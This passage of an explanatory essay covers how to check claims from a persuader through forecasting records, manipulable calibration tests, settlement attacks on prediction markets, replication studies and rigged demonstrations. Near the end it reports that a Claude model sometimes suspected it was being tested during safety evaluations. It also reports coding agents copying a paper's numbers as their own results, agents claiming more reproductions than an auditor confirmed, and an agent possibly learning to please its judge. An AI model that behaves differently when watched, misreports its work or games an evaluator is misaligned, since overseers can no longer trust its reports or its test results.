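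The 1.645 comes from the one-in-20 limit and the 0.842 from the 80 percent chance. One in 20 is far too lenient for a gate, because a persuader with 20 accounts that guess at random has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. To let through only one guesser in 10,000, the listener has to replace 1.645 with 3.719.

| True accuracy | Questions if one guesser in 20 may pass | Questions if one in 10,000 may pass |
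|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 40 | 130 |
| 60 percent | 150 | 520 |
| 55 percent | 620 | 2,100 |

At one question a week, 520 questions take ten years. The questions also have to be independent. A forecaster who answers 150 questions about one election may get most of them right or wrong because of a single polling error. If the correlation between her results on any two questions were only 0.1, the 150 questions would give the listener about as much evidence as nine independent ones.

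### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can come as close to perfect calibration as he likes, whatever the weather does. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that journals repeatedly rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it came out seven years after the first version.

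The forecaster has to randomize. If he doesn't, an opponent who knows his method and controls the weather can make it rain whenever he forecasts less than a 50 percent chance of rain, and keep it dry otherwise. His forecasts will then be off by at least 50 percentage points every day.

If he picks each forecast partly at random, the opponent has to choose the day's weather without knowing which forecast he will pick. Hart's proof that he can now succeed has three steps:

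1. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy. He could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of *N* values. Over many days, the frequencies would come close to his forecasts.
2. So for every strategy the opponent might use, the forecaster has a reply that keeps his calibration error small.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which both sides may randomize. It says that if every opposing strategy has a good enough reply, then some single strategy is good enough against all of them.

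The forecaster can use that single strategy without knowing anything about the weather. Hart remarks that step 3 looks like the fallacy of concluding that, because every child has a mother, someone is the mother of all children. The theorem makes the step valid here. He also shows that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/*N*, so an error of 10 percentage points takes at most 1,000 days.

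Hart's proof doesn't give the strategy, but later proofs do. In one method, the forecaster looks for two neighboring forecasts, such as 45 and 55 percent, where the lower has so far been too low and the higher too high. He then picks one of them at random, with odds chosen so that his errors roughly cancel on average whether or not it rains.

Weather doesn't change in response to forecasts, which usually makes it easier for an ignorant forecaster to give probabilities that match how often it rains. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, he can forecast a 30 percent chance every day.

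Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it just as reliably. Foster and Vohra explain that an opponent trying to make the forecaster fail gains nothing by mixing several probability distributions, because the mixture is just another distribution. If the forecaster knew the mixture, he could announce it and pass. The minimax theorem then gives him a way to pass without knowing the mixture.

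Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that may reject a forecaster at any time but never have to finally accept him, as long as they use only the forecasts he actually made. Keeping the test secret doesn't help either, because a secret choice among several tests works like one test with a random element. Ehud Lehrer shows in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* that a forecaster can simultaneously pass every calibration test a computer could run, though no computer could produce the forecasts needed to do so.

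These theorems allow for any pattern in the data, and faking knowledge may take an impossible amount of computing. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which nobody knows how to do on an ordinary computer. The theorems show that good calibration alone is no evidence of knowledge, but they don't show that charlatans will easily pass every test in practice.

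### Ways to expose an ignorant forecaster

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, get around the impossibility by requiring a complete theory in advance instead of only daily forecasts. The theory must give a probability for tomorrow after every possible history, including histories that never happen. For each theory, the test picks out a set of histories that are practically impossible under the theory, and it rejects the theory if one of them occurs, so a true theory will almost certainly pass. But these sets are spread so widely that, however an ignorant forecaster randomizes, his theory will fail on some histories.

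A test that can't be faked can deter people who know nothing from selling a theory. Suppose Alice pays Bob £100 for his theory and fines him £200 if her test rejects it, and the test rejects a true theory 5 percent of the time. If Bob knows the truth, he expects to gain £90. If he knows nothing but can fake his way through the test just as reliably, he also expects £90, so he signs. If he can't fake it, he might lose about £100, and he will refuse if he judges contracts by their worst case.

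Olszewski and Sandroni admit that if Bob were bolder, he might sign anyway. They don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail their test or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. Hardly anyone who forecasts wars or elections could write down a complete theory.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, find a simpler contract for experts whose skill is knowing where to look. The expert gets a fixed payment for naming the outcome he thinks least likely and pays a fine if it happens. In their example, there are two possible outcomes and two rival models, each giving a different outcome a 75 percent chance. The expert can run a pilot study that points to the right model 75 percent of the time.

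Suppose the payment is £35 and the fine is £80. A charlatan who can't choose between the models will pay the fine half the time, so he expects to lose £5 and refuses. An equally undecided expert can run the study, which cuts the chance of a fine to three in eight. She expects to gain £5, less the cost of the study. But a charlatan who is sure that a particular model is right expects to gain £15, so he signs. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and also deter all charlatans, whatever they believe. If experts can't learn anything after signing, a contract that attracts them all also attracts every charlatan.

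Ranking two forecasters is easier than validating one. The listener multiplies together the probabilities that each gave to what actually happened, and compares the products:

*weight on A = A's product ÷ (A's product + B's product)*

Kavaler and Smorodinsky's *On comparison of expert* (2017) proves that a test based on this comparison is essentially the only one that meets a few natural requirements, including that it never prefer the other forecaster to one who gives the true probabilities. Their *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) adds a version that ranks the forecasters every day. It describes a place where a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60 percent and the other always says 10. After ten days with five days of rain, the formula puts over 99 percent of the weight on the first forecaster, even though he is also wrong, because the ranking only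 shows which of the two is better.

Comparing forecasters is most useful when at least one of them knows something. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test that compares their forecasts will probably identify him unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that two ignorant forecasters, working separately, can pass a comparative test meant to select only someone who knows the truth.

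The listener should also collect all the forecasts before the forecasters can see one another's. Foster and Sergiu Hart describe in *Calibeating* (2022) how to beat another forecaster's Brier score by the amount of her miscalibration. Suppose it rains on 90 percent of the days for which an expert says 70 percent. Someone who knows nothing about weather can say 90 whenever she says 70. On those days he will score 0.09 and she 0.13. His correction is useful, but he can't make it once she stops publishing.

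Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that pays two forecasters according to how their Brier scores compare. Each receives a small bonus, and the one with the worse score pays the other the difference. Someone who knows the true odds can expect at least the bonus, because no rival can expect a better score. An ignorant forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case will refuse it if he fears that his rival knows the odds. The contract fails if two ignorant forecasters agree to give the same answers, since both then collect the bonus.

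Records of advice are harder to compare, because nobody sees what would have happened if people had followed the advice they rejected. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. If both commit at the same time, a suitable scoring system can eventually identify the better-informed side. If one side responds to the other's choice, as oppositions usually do, no such system works in general. Even a system that identifies the better-informed side gives the government a reason to make bad decisions. With two options, such a system can't guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random would achieve that much. A listener who wants a usable record should therefore ask for forecasts rather than advice.

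All these tests and contracts depend on the forecaster caring mainly about passing or the payment. A persuader who would gain £10,000 from a false belief will risk a £200 fine.

### An informed forecaster who wants to steer

A well-informed forecaster can mislead a listener while staying perfectly calibrated. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance on half the days and a 20 percent chance on the rest, and the forecaster knows which days are which. The listener acts whenever the forecast is 50 percent or more, and the forecaster wants her to act as often as possible. If he tells the truth, she acts on half the days. If he says 50 percent every day, she acts every day, and he stays perfectly calibrated because the event happens half the time.

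This follows from a general result in Jain and Perchet (2026), *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*. A calibrated forecaster can hide the true chances by giving the same forecast on days when they differ, but in the long run that forecast has to equal the average chance on those days. If the listener acted only on forecasts of 60 percent or more, the forecaster couldn't say 60 percent every day. But he could say it on all the 80 percent days and half of the 20 percent days, so the listener would act on three quarters of all days.

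To see what this costs her, suppose acting gains her £1 if the event happens and loses her £1 if it doesn't. As before, she acts at 50 percent or more.

| What the forecaster says | Days she acts | Calibrated? | Brier score | Her average gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, 80 or 20 percent | Half | Yes | 0.16 | 30p |
| 50 percent every day | All | Yes | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80 percent every day | All | No | 0.34 | 0 |

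Jain and Perchet show that the forecaster can do as well as if he could commit in advance to a rule about what to reveal, which economists call Bayesian persuasion. Their example is a financial website that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5 or 95 percent. Vague forecasts keep users on the site longer, while sharp ones improve its reputation, so the site does best by announcing 15 or 85 percent. To stay calibrated, it has to say 85 percent on one ninth of the days when the true chance is 5 percent.

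The Brier score reveals some of this blurring, since 0.25 is worse than 0.16. But the listener can't know that 0.16 was possible unless somebody else achieves it, so she needs a rival forecaster who doesn't share the first one's interests. She can also check calibration separately on different kinds of days. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, the chance of rain is 80 percent after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one, so a forecaster who always says 50 percent is off by 30 percentage points in each group. To pass these checks, he has to use the patterns she knows about, though he can still hide whatever only he knows.

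Calibration gives her some protection. Jain and Perchet prove that if she always makes the best choice for a calibrated forecast, she will do at least as well in the long run as she would have by sticking to any one choice every day. The forecaster can still withhold what he knows, but he can't leave her worse off than if she had ignored him. However, the guarantee applies only to her average result over many days with about the same stakes.

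### Reputations built to be spent

A persuader can forecast honestly for years and then lie when it matters most. Joel Sobel analyzed this in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, a listener receives reports from someone who may be a friend or an enemy, and she learns after each decision whether the report was true. The enemy tells the truth while little is at stake, so that he looks like a friend, and lies once the stakes are high enough.

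In Sobel's model, one lie exposes the enemy. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), consider insiders and financial gurus whose information is sometimes wrong. Because honest gurus also make mistakes, a false tip only partly damages a dishonest guru's reputation. He can rebuild it with a few true tips and then mislead investors again.

One lie barely changes the average score of a forecaster with a long record. Suppose a forecaster with 519 honest forecasts says 95 percent on one more question, knowing that the event won't happen. This adds less than 0.002 to his average Brier score. His earlier forecasts don't help a listener identify him as a liar, because an honest person and a patient liar would have made the same ones.

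A listener can make lying unprofitable for a forecaster by relying on his record only for decisions where he would gain less from a lie than he would lose by exposure. If his reputation earns him £10 per forecast, and each later payment is worth 1 percent less to him than the one before, the reputation is worth about £1,000, and he has a reason to lie when a lie would bring him more than that. When he could gain more, the listener should ask for a different kind of certificate, or for a deposit that he forfeits if he is wrong.

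Rare disasters cause a similar problem without any sudden change in behavior. Foster and Vohra mention fund managers who can look good for long periods because their investments hide a small chance of an enormous loss. A forecaster can do the same by saying 0.1 percent when the true chance is 1 percent. Across 100 independent questions, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the events will happen, in which case he looks slightly better than an honest rival. Even on average, the Brier score penalizes him by less than 0.0001 per question. A logarithmic scoring rule penalizes him much more heavily, but the listener sees that penalty only after a disaster happens.

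### Which forecasts are in the record

If 1,024 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all ten right. In an old swindle based on this arithmetic, a man writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that a share price will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, he writes only to the people who received the correct forecast, and again tells half of them one thing and half the other. After ten weeks, ten people have seen him make ten correct forecasts in a row, and he offers to sell them an eleventh forecast.

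Those ten people's evidence is all true, but they can't see the letters that went to everyone else. An AI system could run thousands of forecasting accounts for very little money, so a perfect record from an unknown source is weaker evidence of skill than it used to be. The listener can ask forecasters to register under a verified identity before they start, and count every forecast they make. If she can't arrange that, she should ignore the old record and set new questions, since a lucky guesser will get only about half of them right.

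She should choose those questions herself, because the choice affects the score. Someone who gives a 99 percent probability to each of a hundred near-certain events will have a Brier score close to zero. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions, or if somebody has adjusted them for difficulty.

A persuader can also earn a record in one field and use it in another. Sports results are plentiful and settle within days, so he can quickly show real skill at predicting them and then offer a forecast about a war. Forecasting skill carries over to some extent. In the tournaments Tetlock helped run for American intelligence agencies, the best forecasters did well on a wide range of political and economic questions. But those questions were all of roughly the same kind, with clear answers within about a year. If someone has 450 settled forecasts about football and 50 about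 wars, a listener judging his next forecast about a war should rely mainly on the 50, because the football forecasts only hint that he is generally careful. An overall score mixes the two, so the listener should ask for separate scores by subject and by how far ahead he was forecasting.

### Forecasts that bring about their outcome

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described a healthy bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A respected forecaster who gave the failure a 90 percent chance would receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If he had said the bank was safe, the depositors might have stayed, and he would have scored just as well.

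In cases like this, more than one forecast can come true, and a persuader can pick the one whose consequences he likes best. An accurate record is then evidence of his influence rather than his knowledge. The same applies when someone forecasts a company's plans and can also change them. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out a list of words because people had bet on whether they would be said during the call. The sums were small, and he did it openly as a joke, but anyone who had known of his intention could have made perfect forecasts.

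The listener can avoid much of this by scoring forecasts that stay sealed until the outcome is known. A sealed forecast that a bank will fail can't start a run on it, although the forecaster may still act to make the forecast come true. She should also leave out questions whose outcome the forecaster, or anyone who pays him, can control.

### Attacks on settlement

Somebody has to decide how each question came out. A persuader who can influence that decision doesn't need to forecast well.

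Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, leaves disputed questions to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. In March 2025, it had a market worth about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The vote settled the question as "yes", although no deal had been reached and Ukraine did not sign one until April 30. One holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification of the rules, but it refused to refund the losers.

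An attacker can also target the source used to settle a bet. In November 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group whose maps of Ukraine are widely used, said someone had made an unauthorized edit to its map overnight. The edit showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. According to the news site 404 Media, a Polymarket contract on that advance relied on the map and paid out before the institute removed the edit.

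Even honest people can disagree about what the wording of a question means. In the summer of 2025, Polymarket's customers bet more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers that many news outlets called a suit, and after a long dispute the market settled as "no".

These cases involved money, but a false settlement also corrupts every forecasting record that includes the question. The listener should fix each question's wording and the source that will settle it in advance, and prefer questions that several independent sources can settle. She can wait a few days for corrections before scoring them. If one disputed answer would decide whether a forecaster passes, she should calculate his score under each possible answer. Some important questions never settle, so a forecasting record can't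 test them directly.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, a test that uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, it reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Both scores are adjusted for question difficulty, because the superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024 and the models had answered many others since. The best models already outperformed the general public. If they kept improving at the same rate, the institute expected them to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

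Much stronger models have come out since that report, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed. Systems built for forecasting were also doing well by then. One from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, ahead of most of its several hundred human entrants. The tournament had only about 60 questions, which is too few to separate forecasters of nearly equal skill.

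AI systems make forecasting records more practical for a listener who accepts only claims she can check. One system can answer 520 questions in an afternoon, although she still has to wait for the outcomes. She also needs a rival forecaster to help her notice when an informed persuader is obscuring what he knows, and a cheap AI system can fill that role.

An AI system may seem to predict last year's events because its training data described them or because it finds the answers in a web search, so only forecasts it made before the outcome should count. A record also applies only to the version of the system that made the forecasts, and a company can replace the model or change its instructions overnight. Several AI forecasters trained on similar text may also share faults, as proof checkers can.

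## Reproducible demonstrations

A demonstration that other people can repeat lets a listener test a claim without trusting its source, whereas a forecasting record gives her a reason to trust the source. Suppose a man says his fuel additive cuts a car's fuel use by 10 percent. He drives around a track in front of an audience, and a gauge shows a saving of 12 percent. The audience still has to trust him, because he chose the car, the track, the gauge and the day.

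A demonstration of a fuel additive becomes a certificate when the seller meets four conditions. He writes down the procedure beforehand, including the dose, the kind of car and the way to measure fuel. He also states beforehand what counts as success, such as an average fuel saving of at least 8 percent over 20 trips. People he didn't choose then carry out the procedure, using cars and scales he didn't supply. If he hasn't written down the procedure, he can blame any failure on the testers, and if he hasn't defined success, he can point to whatever happened to improve, such as a quieter engine.

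### Kinds of replication

People use the word "replication" for several different checks. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes three of them. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same analysis of the same data. Robustness means getting a similar result from other reasonable analyses of those data. Replicability means getting a similar result from new data. A researcher can also test a claim by a different method.

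| Check | With the fuel additive | Mainly rules out | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | Recalculate the saving from the seller's log | Arithmetic mistakes and misreported results | An invented log |
| Same data, other analyses | Leave out short trips, or adjust for temperature | A result that depends on one analyst's choices | An invented or lucky log |
| New data, same method | Drive 20 more trips | Luck and invented data | A gauge that is wrong every time |
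| Another method | Work out fuel use from the exhaust gases | A fault in one instrument or design | A fault that both methods share |

A persuader will prefer to offer his data for reanalysis, since he can invent data that reproduce perfectly.

### The replication record

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had found statistically significant effects, meaning effects large enough that luck alone would produce them less than one time in 20. Only 36 percent of the repetitions did, and their effects were about half as large on average.

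The largest recent test comes from SCORE, a program funded by the American defense research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance, and the replicators used the original materials where they could. The samples were large enough that a typical attempt had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

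Forty-nine percent of the papers replicated by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Another 40 percent showed no significant effect, and 10 percent showed a significant effect that conflicted with the original. The median correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Tyner and colleagues also tried 12 other standards of success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29 to 75 percent. If a listener doesn't choose a standard beforehand, there is therefore a lot of room to argue about whether a replication succeeded.

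Other SCORE teams tested reproducibility and robustness. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24 percent of 600 papers. The researchers reran the analyses of 143 papers and matched the original results precisely for 54 percent. The match rate was 77 percent where they had both data and code, and 11 percent where they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. For each of another 100 papers, at least five analysts worked independently on the same data. About 74 percent of these analyses supported the original conclusion, but only 34 percent gave nearly the same number.

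Newer papers have similar problems. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes checks of 64 articles that the journal published in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58 percent of the articles from the final datasets, but only 28 percent from the raw data. Researchers decide whom to exclude and how to define their variables before creating the final dataset, so a listener should ask for the raw data.

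These figures don't apply to chemistry or engineering, and some replications will fail by chance even when the claims are true. SCORE also selected only positive results, which tend to shrink when studies are repeated. Still, publication in a good journal clearly doesn't guarantee that a social science claim is true. Easier checks can't replace more laborious ones, since SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. But people predicted with up to 78 percent accuracy which claims would replicate, so a listener who can't repeat every study could use forecasts to decide which to repeat first.

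### What one repetition can settle

A theory yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone can't determine which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

In September 2011, a team running a detector called OPERA, under a mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from the CERN laboratory had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. This seemed to contradict Einstein's theory of relativity, but the result depended on the team having the right distance, the clocks agreeing and every cable delaying its signal by the expected amount. The team repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed one suspected source of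 error, and got about 62 nanoseconds. A few months later, they found a badly connected optical fiber that had been delaying a timing signal, and a smaller clock fault that had the opposite effect. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, found no sign that neutrinos were faster than light.

OPERA's autumn repetition reproduced the earlier result because it used the same faulty connection. Most physicists rightly kept their confidence in relativity throughout, given how much other evidence supported it. But a persuader can also dismiss a contrary result to protect a false claim. If a fuel additive saves no fuel, the seller can blame the humidity. The OPERA team's explanation was respectable because they could check it by measuring the delay with the fiber loose and with it tight. The seller should likewise have to name a humidity at which the additive will work and submit to a new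 test.

In social science, it can be hard to say what counts as the same experiment. Tyner and colleagues ask whether someone repeating a 2009 American study that used Barack Obama as an example should use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Critics of the 2015 project complained that a study asking Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service was replicated by asking Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

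Some made-up numbers show how far one attempt should move a listener. Suppose she gives a claim a 50 percent chance of being true. A false claim passes a replication 5 percent of the time. A true claim passes 90 percent of the time if the replicators get the conditions right, but there is one chance in five that they miss something essential, and then it also passes only 5 percent of the time:

*chance that a true claim passes = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73*

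One failure should lower her estimate to about 22 percent, and a second, by a team that wouldn't make the same mistake, to about 7 percent. One success should raise it to about 94 percent. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that a flaw in the design lets a false claim pass as easily as a true one, one success should raise it only to about 86 percent, and repeating the same design won't rule out the flaw.

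*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reports that with samples of the usual size, the methods SCORE used can't reliably determine whether a replication succeeded. One original study and one replication often contain too little information. The listener still has to accept or reject the claim, so she should decide beforehand how many repetitions she wants and how many must succeed.

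### How a persuader can rig a demonstration

The simplest trick is to run many trials and show one. In 2008, the British illusionist Derren Brown showed television viewers an uncut film of himself tossing ten heads in a row with an ordinary coin. He later revealed that he had spent about nine hours tossing it. A fair coin takes an average of 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 tosses to land heads *k* times in a row, which is 2,046 tosses for ten heads.

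A listener can protect herself by counting only trials that the claimant registered in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Requiring registration also causes delay, because someone who makes an honest discovery by accident has to register a new trial and repeat the work.

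A reproducible demonstration may still mislead if the claimant controls a condition that nobody else has noticed. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test and turned up the pollution controls during it. Even independent testers got a clean result if they followed the published procedure. Engineers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads and measured up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

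Testers can guard against this by varying the conditions in ways the claimant can't foresee. The results then become noisier, since real roads have hills and traffic. If the spread of the results doubles, the testers need four times as many trials for the same precision.

A persuader who supplies the equipment has even more control over a demonstration. According to the journalist John Carreyrou, the blood-testing company Theranos would put a visitor's blood into its small device, then take the sample away to test it on other machines once the visitor had left the room. Checkers can use their own instruments and write their own software, but they will then fail to reproduce many true claims. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce machine-learning papers. The best agent succeeded with 41 percent of the papers whose authors had released everything,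 while the best rate for papers without code was 15 percent. The two groups contained different papers, so the missing code may not account for the whole gap.

For software, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, suggest an easier precaution: changing one input that ought to matter and running the check again. If it still passes, the program wasn't using that input. This would catch a program that prints the expected answer whatever the input, but not one that can detect the altered input.

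A persuader who offers only a recording may not have to repeat the demonstration. In 2018, the truck maker Nikola released a film of its electric truck moving along a road. An investment firm later reported that the truck had been rolling downhill, and Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power. Software can now also generate a film of something that never happened. Cameras that sign their files can show that nobody altered a film, but a signature would not have exposed the problem with Nikola's film, because the truck did move along the road.

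Datasets are recordings too. In 2014, the journal *Science* published a study claiming that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change voters' minds about same-sex marriage for months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to run a similar study and couldn't get nearly as many people to respond. With Peter Aronow, they found strong evidence that the data were invented, and *Science* retracted the paper in 2015. The safest policy is to treat any recording as part of the claim and ask for a fresh demonstration at a time and place the listener chooses. However, somebody has to travel to the demonstration, and an event that can't be repeated can't be certified this way.

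Finally, a persuader can influence the replicators, even if they are honest. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by watching for a slight brightening of a faint light. Dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing the effect too. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed an essential prism in the dark, but the experimenters kept reporting the same readings. Replicators should therefore take measurements without knowing which result would support the claim.

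If a persuader might bribe laboratories, the listener should choose at random which ones test his claim. Suppose 20 laboratories could do the work, the persuader has bought five of them, and the listener picks three. If she accepts a claim only when all three confirm it, he has about a 0.9 percent chance of getting a false claim accepted. But there is a 60 percent chance that he has bought at least one of the three, so he could often block a rival's true claim. If she requires only two confirmations, he has about a 14 percent chance of getting a false claim accepted and the same chance of blocking a true one. The listener also has to pay the laboratories herself or find a neutral party who will, and the work can take many people. *PaperRepro* (2026) mentions a project that needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers.

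### Good behavior outside the test

A demonstration can show that something can happen, but it is much less suited to showing that something never will. If a device works in all 300 tests, the listener can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time, but only if the tests are a random sample of the occasions she cares about. Volkswagen's diesel cars would have passed 300 laboratory emissions tests in a row and still exceeded the limits on the road, because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions during them.

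Claims about intentions are even harder to demonstrate. An accountant who never steals during audits may be honest or merely careful, and more audits won't show which. Tests that subjects can't distinguish from ordinary work help, but they are harder to design for cleverer subjects. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. Good behavior in those tests is weaker evidence of how such a model will behave when it believes nobody is checking. Even undetectable tests would establish only how a subject behaves, not why, and some reasons for behaving well might disappear when circumstances change.

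### AI agents as replicators

With AI agents, the remedies could take much less work, at least for research done on computers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code got 93 percent right and Codex 62 percent. Because the researchers had already checked by hand that all but ten of the results were reproducible, the scores measure how well the agents work rather than how reliable social science is. The other ten could not be reproduced because data or code was missing.

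The ten impossible tasks are more revealing, because the right answer was to say that nobody could reproduce the result from those materials.

| What the agent received | Claude Code answered correctly | Codex answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, with an instruction to favor results close to the paper's | 70% | 60% |

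When the agents went wrong, they tended to copy numbers from the paper and present them as their own results. Seeing the paper was enough to cause this in Claude Code, and the instruction made it no worse. The instruction had more effect on Codex. Ten tasks is a very small sample, but the lesson resembles Wood's. Hiding the paper from the agents is a remedy that would lower their scores only slightly, since having it raised scores on the full set of tasks by only about one point for Claude Code and three for Codex.

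Agents do less well when they have to rebuild a study themselves. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), they usually reached the same broad conclusions as the original researchers but matched the exact estimates only when they had the code. Salunkhe and colleagues ran four agents once each on 100 machine-learning papers. The agents claimed 128 successes, but a separate AI auditor that examined their logs confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes when the auditor confirmed 10, while another claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the auditor confirmed. In nine runs, the agent simply repeated a number from the authors' files.

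The test didn't include any Claude, GPT or Gemini model, so stronger agents might do considerably better. Even so, a failed run would be hard to interpret. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but didn't reproduce the published number, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't say whether the agent, the hardware, chance or the paper was responsible. The runs were cheap, however, at about $12 each, or about $66 per confirmed reproduction.

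At that price, people can check the papers from a whole conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23 percent. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so an agent's report that a paper failed is a reason to check again. The organizers rechecked every claimed refutation.

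Developers are also training agents for this work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Faraday, that was given papers with a figure hidden in each and had an hour to recreate the experiment behind it, on a smaller scale if necessary. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 percent of tasks from a field it hadn't trained on. An AI judge scored the tasks, and Faraday had trained on the same judge's verdicts, so it may partly have learned to produce what that judge rates highly. However, human experts agreed with the judge in a sample of cases where it had rated Faraday higher.

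Running more agents doesn't necessarily add independent replications. Eigner and colleagues point out that two AI systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. They recommend fixing the exact wording of each claim before any check, and having each tool work from that wording instead of from another tool's code. A thousand runs of one model can share the same misunderstanding, so the listener should use different models and have a person confirm that the models tested the claim she cares about.

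These agents also cannot drive the cars in the additive test. Gusev and Bernal Neira had swarms of agents work in six research fields. In the one field that needed a laboratory, the agents could only propose experiments for others to carry out. For claims about the physical world, a listener can use agents to look for mistakes in the data and analysis, and spend what she saves on having people repeat the experiment.

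## Misleading with claims that are all true

Even if no false proof, forecast or demonstration ever passed the checks, a persuader could still mislead a listener by choosing which true claims to present. For example, a software company could publish machine-checked proofs that 30 parts of its program never crash and say nothing about the 31st. Every proof would be valid, but a customer could still conclude that the whole program is safe.

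### Ten verified heads

A persuader wants a listener to believe that a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. The listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this is true and a 90 percent chance that the coin is fair. He sends her ten genuine, tamper-proof recordings of the coin landing heads. Her conclusion should depend on how many times he tossed the coin.

If he tossed the coin only ten times, the recordings are strong evidence that it is biased, because ten heads in a row are about 58 times as likely with the biased coin as with a fair one. If he tossed it 100 times and picked out ten heads, the recordings are almost no evidence, because he would have had ten heads to show her with either coin.

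| Tosses he made | Chance of at least ten heads, fair coin | Chance of at least ten heads, biased coin | Her estimate that the coin is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 87% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 39% | 69% |
| 20 | 59% | 99.6% | 16% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 10% |

The ten recordings could be identical in all four cases, so a verifier that checks them one at a time can't tell the cases apart. The listener has to ask how likely someone who wanted to convince her would be to have these recordings to send.

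### How silence can give everything away

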